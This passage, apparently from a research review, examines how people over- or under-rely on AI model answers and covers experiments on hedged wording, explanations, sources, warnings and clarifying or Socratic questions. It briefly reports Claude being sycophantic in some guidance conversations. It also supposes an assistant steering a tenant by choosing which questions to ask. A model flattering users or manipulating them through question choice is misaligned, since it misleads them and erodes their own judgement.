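Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect than "I'm not sure", and that effect could have been due to chance. People who read "I'm not sure" were also less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid that wording even though it helped most.

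### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The clearest comparison of explanations and sources comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In its main experiment, 308 Americans answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and for the wrong answers the researchers asked it why the wrong answer was correct. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

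| What participants saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

When shown only Theta's answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young (they don't, because echidnas also lay eggs). Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed, so some of this agreement wasn't reliance on Theta.

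Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, though the researchers stress the increase in overreliance, meaning agreement with wrong answers. Because Theta was right half the time, the share of correct final answers rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. Sources alone raised it to 52.6% and were the only addition that clearly reduced agreement with wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

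Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. Consistent with this, people wanted to ask a further question 65.3% of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, but 27.6% of the time when the wrong answer came with an explanation. The drop was similar when Theta was right. Giving reasons unprompted can therefore discourage people from asking for them, whether or not the reasons are good.

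Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked on every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click. Some of this difference may be because the people who clicked were already more careful. Even those who clicked usually gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

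Sources can also help users find a faulty assumption. In a smaller study described in the same paper, a participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, but found the mistake after checking the sources.

An explanation can help users when it visibly contradicts the answer. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Even with such contradictions, people agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation didn't contradict itself. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and these arose by chance, so differences between the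 questions could explain part of the gap.

### Voice, traces and chat

An assistant that writes "I" sounds more like a speaker than one that calls itself "the system". The medical experiment suggests that first-person wording makes an expression of doubt more effective. It might also make a confident claim more persuasive, but the experiment didn't test this. In a small study, 24 people asked a chatbot trivia questions and compared "I" with "the system" in both confident and doubtful answers. Confident wording made the chatbot seem more competent and made people more likely to choose it as their main source. The choice between "I" and "the system" had less consistent effects. Some people thought the chatbot seemed more honest when it used "I" to express doubt, but that doesn't show they were more likely to accept its answers.

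Whether or not they are faithful, reasoning traces might reassure users by showing apparent effort, or give them a particular step to dispute. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied two collections of real conversations, comparing how often users asked for support with how often they disputed an answer. Replies with a visible trace tended to draw disputes in one collection and requests for support in the other. But the collections contain different models, users and tasks, and assistants may write traces more often for questions that people would argue about anyway. We therefore can't tell from these results whether seeing a trace would make the tenant more or less likely to accept the "no".

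The chat format also hides information that other displays leave in view. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people, mostly computer science students, solved problems about a simulated factory, such as which cutting machine wasted the most energy while idle. They used a GPT-4o chatbot for some problems and a dashboard of charts and tables for others. Twelve people rated the chatbot as more useful, and two the dashboard. When speed mattered, 15 said they would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard. When confidence mattered, 18 chose the dashboard and the other two chose both.

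Many participants in Figliè and colleagues' study liked that the chatbot could give them an answer to a single question, but the dashboard let them see the underlying figures. Some tested the chatbot by asking the same question again. The chatbot was clearly faster than the dashboard on two of the four problems and clearly more accurate on one. The study covered preferences and performance but didn't measure how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether they relied on it too much.

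In an experiment reported in Blanchard and colleagues' review, people choosing a car used either ordinary search or a language model that sometimes gave wrong information about the cars. Those who used the model reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a chat interface helps people judge answers.

### Warnings and indicators

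Bo and colleagues tested three ways of reducing overreliance on GPT-4o. The first was a disclaimer that encouraged people to verify the answer. The second highlighted words the model was uncertain about. The third removed the direct answer, so that people had to work it out from the advice. The 400 participants attempted two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, with a bonus for correct answers.

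The researchers could use the jars to study advice that is wrong but still useful. One jar held 403 chickpeas. If someone guesses 150 and the assistant says 250, following the advice improves the guess even though both numbers are far too low. Counting every accepted wrong answer as overreliance would misclassify this sensible decision.

The interventions reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, good or bad. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the advice. It also marks uncertainty about individual words, which may not reflect uncertainty about the claim. Removing the direct answer helped people keep to their own judgement when they should, but they took much longer. In some conditions, people's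 confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one.

The disclaimer's success is surprising, because general warnings have the weakest and most mixed record of the methods in Blanchard and colleagues' review. In one study they describe, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. The difference may be that people can recheck a logic question using only the text in front of them, while a student who doubts a diagnosis may not know what to check. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task. The tenant would know what to look for if warned that the assistant often confuses the housing laws of different countries.

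Some developers have considered attaching an accuracy indicator to each answer. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's reply to one question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the replies were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the reply came with a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources, sources with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator.

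Among people who saw some sign of confidence, replies marked as high-confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and those marked as low-confidence scored 3.62. Correct replies also scored 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The marking thus affected people's judgements about as much as actual correctness did, and both effects were small. Once the researchers revealed whether the reply was correct, people no longer needed the indicator, and its type stopped making a detectable difference to trust. The experiment did not test whether people would have acted on the replies.

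Interviews with eight AI users suggest that one reason such indicators have little effect is that users interpret them differently. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, and others the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the assistant had already double-checked. If the tenant's "no" came with "85%" and the tenant read it that way, they would have a reason not to look up the law.

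### When lower trust doesn't change behaviour

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to show users exactly which parts of an assistant's answer have support. The system splits the answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. In a test, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA questioned an assistant about some papers and then edited a text that a language model had written. Each did this once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations.

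Trust in the language model was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. Reliance did not change significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured it by how much of the original text remained:

reliance = 1 − (word edits needed to turn the draft into the final text / length of the longer text).

The score measures how much of the text participants left unchanged, ignoring common words such as "the" and changes between forms of the same word. A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing else. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations. With only 26 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The score also can't distinguish someone who checked a sentence and found it correct from someone who never read it, and a careful editor who corrects one crucial number would score close to 1.

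Still, participants' comments suggest that some had doubts they didn't act on. They had about 20 minutes for each task, the system was slow, and many found the PaperTrail display cluttered. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that a display that exposes the model's errors might make people trust the system as a whole while trusting the model less.

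A user can rationally trust an answer less and still not check it. Suppose that checking an answer would take $15 worth of the tenant's time and that acting on a wrong answer would cost $100. If a check would always reveal an error, it is worth making only when the chance of error is above 15%. A warning that raises the tenant's estimate of that chance from 5% to 10% lowers their trust but doesn't make checking worthwhile. A link to the right section of the statute could reduce the cost of checking to $3, which would make checking worthwhile at either estimate. This may be why sources helped more than many warnings did.

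People also have doubts that they don't know how to resolve. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in GPT-4's answers and recorded how 77 people used them to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan trips. Those who adopted fewer errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted, while those who adopted more errors often copied whole passages. Some of the latter hesitated over an answer and asked GPT-4 about it, but still accepted the error.

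The smaller study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* had a similar result. After 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, the researchers encouraged them to challenge it with prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". The participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for greater confidence was that ChatGPT had repeated itself. If the tenant asks "Are you sure?", it may feel like checking but add no new evidence.

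People's reports of their own habits don't establish how often they check a chatbot's answers. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, only 39 said they never did. This is compatible with the low rate of clicking in the Theta experiment, since someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say they sometimes check. People may also take more care with their own questions than with an experimenter's.

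### Checking in real conversations

Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify users' replies to an assistant in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections, recorded between 2023 and 2025. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of those cases, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

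This is more questioning than the experiments might suggest, but the figures aren't comparable. The collections don't record clicks or searches, so someone who read the statute in another window and then carried on counts as accepting the answer. Exchanges in which the user never replied are missing, including those where the user accepted the answer and left. One collection consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly, which may be unusually argumentative. Biswas and Lin also didn't check whether the assistants were right, so their 28.7% can't be converted into a rate of overreliance or underreliance.

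The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned the assistant more than 70% of the time. Some of these users may have been unusually careful, and others may have had an assistant that kept making mistakes.

Users checked answers slightly more often when the wording expressed doubt, as the experiments would predict. After allowing for topic, length and other differences, their odds of asking for support rather than accepting such an answer were 10% higher, and their odds of disputing it were 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, users asked for support more often when an answer expressed doubt, but disputed it less often. The features of an answer predicted users' replies poorly, with a score of 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The topic, the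 type of request and how far the conversation had gone predicted them a little better, at 0.592.

In the real conversations, users checked and disputed answers more often when the answers included links. But in the Theta experiment, which assigned links at random, links made people less likely to want to ask a further question. In ordinary use, an assistant may provide links because the user is already sceptical, so the real conversations can't show whether the links or the scepticism came first.

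About 32% of the assistants' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address. A hand check suggested that about a third of the apparent appeals to authority were false positives, which would still leave about 16 appeals for every address. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved, but users still often read that experts agree without being told which experts.

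### Older models and more accurate ones

Developers have since replaced the models behind most of these experiments. A search assistant from 2023 answered the medical questions, and GPT-4o produced Theta's answers and the advice in Bo and colleagues' study. The effects on readers could still hold with newer models, because a doubtful phrase means the same thing whichever model writes it. The best-supported findings, each from several experiments, are that doubtful wording lowers acceptance and that explanations raise it even for wrong answers. The findings on visible contradictions, PaperTrail and the factory dashboard each rest on one study, and the last two studies had fewer than 30 participants.

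The benefit of making users more cautious depends much more on how often the model is right. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and a warning reduces acceptance of right answers from 95% to 90% and of wrong answers from 75% to 50%. If the assistant is right half the time, as Theta was, then over 100 questions the warning makes users reject 2.5 more right answers and 12.5 more wrong ones. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, they reject 4.75 more right answers and only 1.25 more wrong ones. The warning improves users' accuracy only when the assistant is right less than about 83% of the time. Above that level, it could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with the dose of a drug.

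More accurate models may also make fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradicting their own population figures, so the mistakes that remain may be harder for users to notice. Better models don't guarantee better decisions either. In a medical study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, members of the public using advanced models identified the relevant condition less often than the models did on their own, and these users did no better than people using their usual resources.

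## Assistants that ask users for their reasons

In most of these experiments, the assistant answered and the user decided whether to accept the answer. An assistant can also ask the user questions, before or after it answers. Brandom's practice involves both giving and asking for reasons, so it matters whether an assistant's questions ask for reasons or only collect details.

### Four kinds of question

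A tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit because the carpet is worn. To clarify the request, an assistant asks, "Which country are you in, and how old is the carpet?" The tenant names the country and says the carpet is eight years old, and the assistant answers "no".

An assistant can instead ask the tenant, "Before I answer, what do you think, and why?" The tenant thinks the landlord can charge, because the lease requires a new carpet. The assistant says it disagrees and explains why the clause doesn't settle the matter.

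A challenge usually comes later. After the assistant says "no" and the tenant objects that the lease requires a new carpet, the assistant asks, "What makes you think that clause binds you?" When the tenant replies that the landlord said so, the assistant points out that the landlord gains from that reading of the lease and asks whether anything else supports it.

An assistant can use questions to lead the tenant to an answer it already has in mind. It asks what state a carpet is normally in after eight years, whether this one looks any worse, and what the landlord has lost through the tenant's fault. The tenant concludes that the answer to the last question is "nothing". This method works best when learners can see the answer for themselves, as Plato's enslaved boy could in the drawing. Questions can show the tenant why a rule on wear would be fair, but they can't show whether the tenant's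 country has such a rule.

Clarifying questions only gather input. When the assistant asks how old the carpet is, the tenant may be mistaken, but they aren't being asked to defend anything. An assistant that challenges the tenant treats them as someone with reasons to give, provided a good reply could change its answer. If it asks for the tenant's own judgement and uses the reply only to adjust its tone, it has still just gathered input. If it responds to the tenant's reason, it has treated that reason as worth assessing.

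Leading questions are harder to classify because they treat the tenant as able to follow reasons but assume what those reasons will show. Suppose the tenant mentions that they paid a lower rent in return for replacing the carpet, which is a good reason to think the landlord can charge after all. An assistant that steers the tenant back to its prepared questions is treating that reason as a mistake.

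### Clarifying questions and less careful reading

Assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect the way people read the answer. They gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or finding a flat. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference. For example, the buyer needed a working lock within a week but could fit it themselves or hire someone.

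Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away. Everyone saw one reply that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers had prepared the paragraphs in advance, so both groups saw the same faults.

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and 76% of the sound ones, compared with 61%. The gap between sound and faulty replies hardly changed (24 points compared with 22), so the questions made people more accepting without making them worse at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies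 now suited people's preferences better. Participants who had answered questions asked for a change to suit their preferences in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for those who hadn't.

That doesn't explain why they accepted replies that broke requirements. They accepted 60% of these replies when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in the part that the assistant hadn't asked about, which is close to the 39% among people who got no questions. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their design can't separate. Talking about part of a decision may make that part feel settled, or people may think a paragraph is well considered because it reflects their own choice. Participants who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its replies, although they didn't report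 significantly more trust in it.

A tenant who has told the assistant how old the carpet is may therefore read the paragraph about the carpet less carefully, even though the exchange did nothing to check the law. The risk may be greater than these figures suggest, because a false statement about tenancy law would be a factual error, and factual errors seem harder to find than the faults in the main experiment. Participants could find all of those faults by comparing the reply with a list of requirements on the same screen. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a fault that could be checked against the list and only one found a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment.

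### Deciding before the assistant answers

Researchers have also tried to make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which included making people decide for themselves before they saw an AI system's recommendation. Zheng and colleagues cite this as evidence that such designs can reduce overreliance even though people rate them less favourably. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues turned explanations into questions. Such a system would ask the tenant, "If the lease says you must pay, does it follow that the law lets the landlord charge you?" instead of explaining that a lease can't override the law. People who got questions were better than people who got explanations at judging whether claims were logically sound. Both experiments predate the assistants people use now.

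Asking for the tenant's view first also shows whether the tenant independently agrees with the assistant. In the earlier example, the assistant's answer was right 95% of the time when the tenant agreed with it and 79% of the time when they disagreed. The tenant can use these figures only if they formed an opinion before reading the answer, because afterwards they may believe they had thought the same all along.

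The order matters for the assistant as well. Suppose it reads the tenant's opinion first, and adopts that opinion in a fifth of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. When the two agree, their answer is then right only 88% of the time, because some of the agreement comes from the assistant copying the tenant. An assistant that asks "What do you think?" should therefore work out its own answer before it reads the reply. If the reply contains a new fact, such as the burn in the carpet, the assistant can then revise its answer and say what changed it.

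### What users can do on their own afterwards

Asking users questions might be justified if it taught them to judge claims without help. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fact-checking assistant of the same name. In the study, 961 American adults judged claims about subjects such as public health and politics. Some read a verdict with its supporting sources. Others used a guided version, in which they chose what to examine: the source's record, existing fact-checks, further evidence, or the strongest arguments on each side. The guided version invited them to make a provisional judgement before it showed more evidence, so this was also a later test of having users commit first, though combined with other features. Of the two comparison groups, one checked a claim using whatever websites and tools they liked, and the other read unrelated news.

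| What participants did | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Read a verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Checked with guidance | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Checked on their own | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Guidance helped people no more than a verdict did, either immediately or later. After ten days, people who had used either version of Althea judged new claims about as well as people who had only read the news. Their accuracy on the original claims had fallen from about 85% to 58%, losing most of the earlier gain.

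The 77.1% is weak evidence that people learn to check claims by doing it themselves. Churina and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Only 45.8% of its members came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been better at the task from the start. The group also worked without Althea both times, while the Althea users had it only the first time.

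The test may have missed some learning, because participants judged the new claims without any tool and so couldn't show whether they had learned to look up sources. It is also unclear how much of the judgment the guided version left to users, because the paper describes it in one place as withholding a verdict and in another as giving one after the evidence. The safest conclusion is that one session of guided checking didn't make people better at judging unfamiliar claims on their own.

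Churina and colleagues describe a month-long study by Rani and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. In it, 67 people discussed the truth of news stories with a persuasive AI. The participants' accuracy rose at first, but four weeks later they had become worse at spotting fake stories without help.

Schools offer a more direct test of withholding answers, because pupils practise repeatedly and then sit an exam. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey. While practising mathematics, some pupils used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints and held back the answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Both chatbots improved pupils' practice scores, and the hints helped more. In a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower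 than those who had worked from books. Pupils who had used the hints did about as well as those with books, so holding back answers seems to have prevented the harm without teaching pupils more than books did.

### Authorities that serve understanding

A tenant might have good reason to work through an answer to understand it, even if doing so doesn't make them better at the next question. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliable answers give people less incentive to understand why they are true. If so, people lose more of this understanding as assistants improve.

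*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger 2015) sets out the idea of a Socratic authority and contrasts it with preemption, or the "Hobbesian" approach. A Socratic authority gives the tenant a verdict and also helps them weigh their own reasons, for example by explaining why the lease clause counts for less than they thought and the carpet's age for more. Jäger takes understanding to be a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, which a verdict alone doesn't provide.

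A Socratic authority usually has to ask questions, because it can't put the tenant's reasons in their proper place without knowing what they are. A Hobbesian authority can simply announce the answer. Jäger and Malfatti (2020), in *The social fabric of understanding*, point out that people can also wrongly believe that their views fit together. A tenant might think both that the law overrides leases and that the lease settles the dispute, and never notice the conflict. Such a tenant won't ask for help with the conflict, so the authority has to find it. Jäger and Malfatti think this takes "epistemic empathy", roughly the ability to see how a subject looks from within another person's beliefs.

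### Koralus's philosophy tutor

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, proposes that developers model assistants on a good philosophy tutor. Koralus thinks people will need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, but fears that assistants will steer them towards whatever the designers consider best, so that their judgements are no longer their own. Assistants can avoid this by asking questions, because a question can lead someone to change their mind using their own judgement. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. They then consider a person who believes that it is noon because their watch shows noon. It is noon, but the watch has stopped. Most people decide that this person doesn't know the time, and revise their view of knowledge. The new view is theirs whether a philosopher raised the question or they thought of it themselves.

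A good tutor aims for what Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which a judgement would survive the further questions that matter. People must respond to those questions when they come up, but if they had to consider them all in advance, they couldn't decide anything. Communities of inquirers gradually work out which questions matter. The tenant can ignore the possibility that an evil demon forged the lease, but a housing lawyer would expect them to have considered the carpet's age. A tutor's own opinion influences which questions come up, but a student may finish the course without learning what it is, and may reach a different one.

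Koralus concludes that the assistant must itself be an epistemic agent, meaning something that seeks the truth independently, because otherwise it would have no basis for supporting the tenant's search. This seems too strong. A tenants' charity could print a card with five good questions about deposits, and the card could help the tenant reach a view that holds up, even though the card doesn't seek the truth. Koralus might answer that the people at the charity were seeking the truth, and that a card can't choose its next question based on the tenant's reply. An assistant can, but choosing questions well is different from being answerable for claims. A Socratic assistant might therefore be very useful without being an epistemic agent in Brandom's sense.

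Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate people. A food delivery app that asks "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" may push a hurried customer into a choice they wouldn't make on reflection. An assistant could do the same to the tenant by asking whether $150 is worth an argument, whether they might need a reference and whether they can spare the time. Each question is fair, but if the assistant never asks what the landlord has lost, it steers the tenant towards the $850 as effectively as a verdict would. It also does so less openly, because a verdict gives the tenant something to disagree with.

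Koralus answers that the questions must help people reach a stable judgement, but a tenant can't easily tell whether they do. The tenant could check by starting two conversations, claiming in one that the landlord can charge and in the other that the landlord can't. If the assistant asks hard questions in only one, it may be arguing for a side. But the difference could also be justified because one claim may be much weaker, so the tenant would need to look at which questions the assistant left out.

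### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values the company wants it to have. The January 2026 version (Askell and Carlsmith) says Claude should treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" and avoid giving watered-down help. This favours giving the tenant an answer. But the document also says Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning, which favours asking the tenant what they think.

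The constitution partly reconciles these aims by accepting reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson, and the tenant may want the deposit back without learning housing law. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. Anthropic found an example a few months later. Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of its conversations giving guidance on relationships, and agreeing with people does little for their independent judgement.

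OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) includes the principle "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions without pushing an agenda. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still refers to models that empower developers and users.

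Under the 2025 version's rules, which thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models should also state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that it matters which of these a model does. If an assistant writes "I'm assuming the carpet is about eight years old", the tenant can see the assumption in the answer and correct it. This might avoid the false sense that the matter is settled, though the experiment didn't test this possibility.

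### When a plain answer is better

People don't dislike all questions, even though answering them takes effort. Zheng and colleagues' participants rated the clarifying questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them was an extra effort. People gave lower ratings to designs that made them deliberate. In Churina and colleagues' study, the follow-up session for people who had checked claims on their own was rated 3.5 out of 5, while every other session got at least 4.4. A company that relies on user ratings is therefore likely to add questions that make people feel understood and remove those that make them check claims.

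Withholding an answer is harder to justify than asking a question. If the tenant asks what to do about a carbon monoxide alarm, replying "What do you think it means?" could get them killed. Even when nothing is urgent, an assistant that has an answer and makes the tenant work for it has decided what is good for them. A tenant who asks about a deposit hasn't agreed to be taught, unlike a pupil who signs up with a tutor. Koralus objects to designs that steer people according to someone else's aims, and a compulsory lesson does that too.

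An assistant can avoid most of this problem by telling the tenant that it has an answer and asking whether they want it now. The offer makes tutoring less effective, because a pupil in a hurry will take the answer. Learners who know they would do this can still choose for themselves by turning the offer off beforehand.

A plain answer is also better when the user can't work it out by reasoning, as with the legal deadline for the tenant to dispute a deduction. Asking for reasons is of little use when the user has already given them, or can check the answer faster than they could discuss it. Questions are more useful when the tenant knows something the assistant doesn't, or when the decision depends on what the tenant values, as it does with the landlord's offer of $850.

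In the deposit dispute, an assistant that knows which country the dispute is in should probably say "no" immediately, name the statute and ask about any facts that could change the answer. Asking for the tenant's reasons makes more sense once the tenant objects, because the tenant has then made a claim, and the assistant's next answer should depend on how well the tenant can support it.
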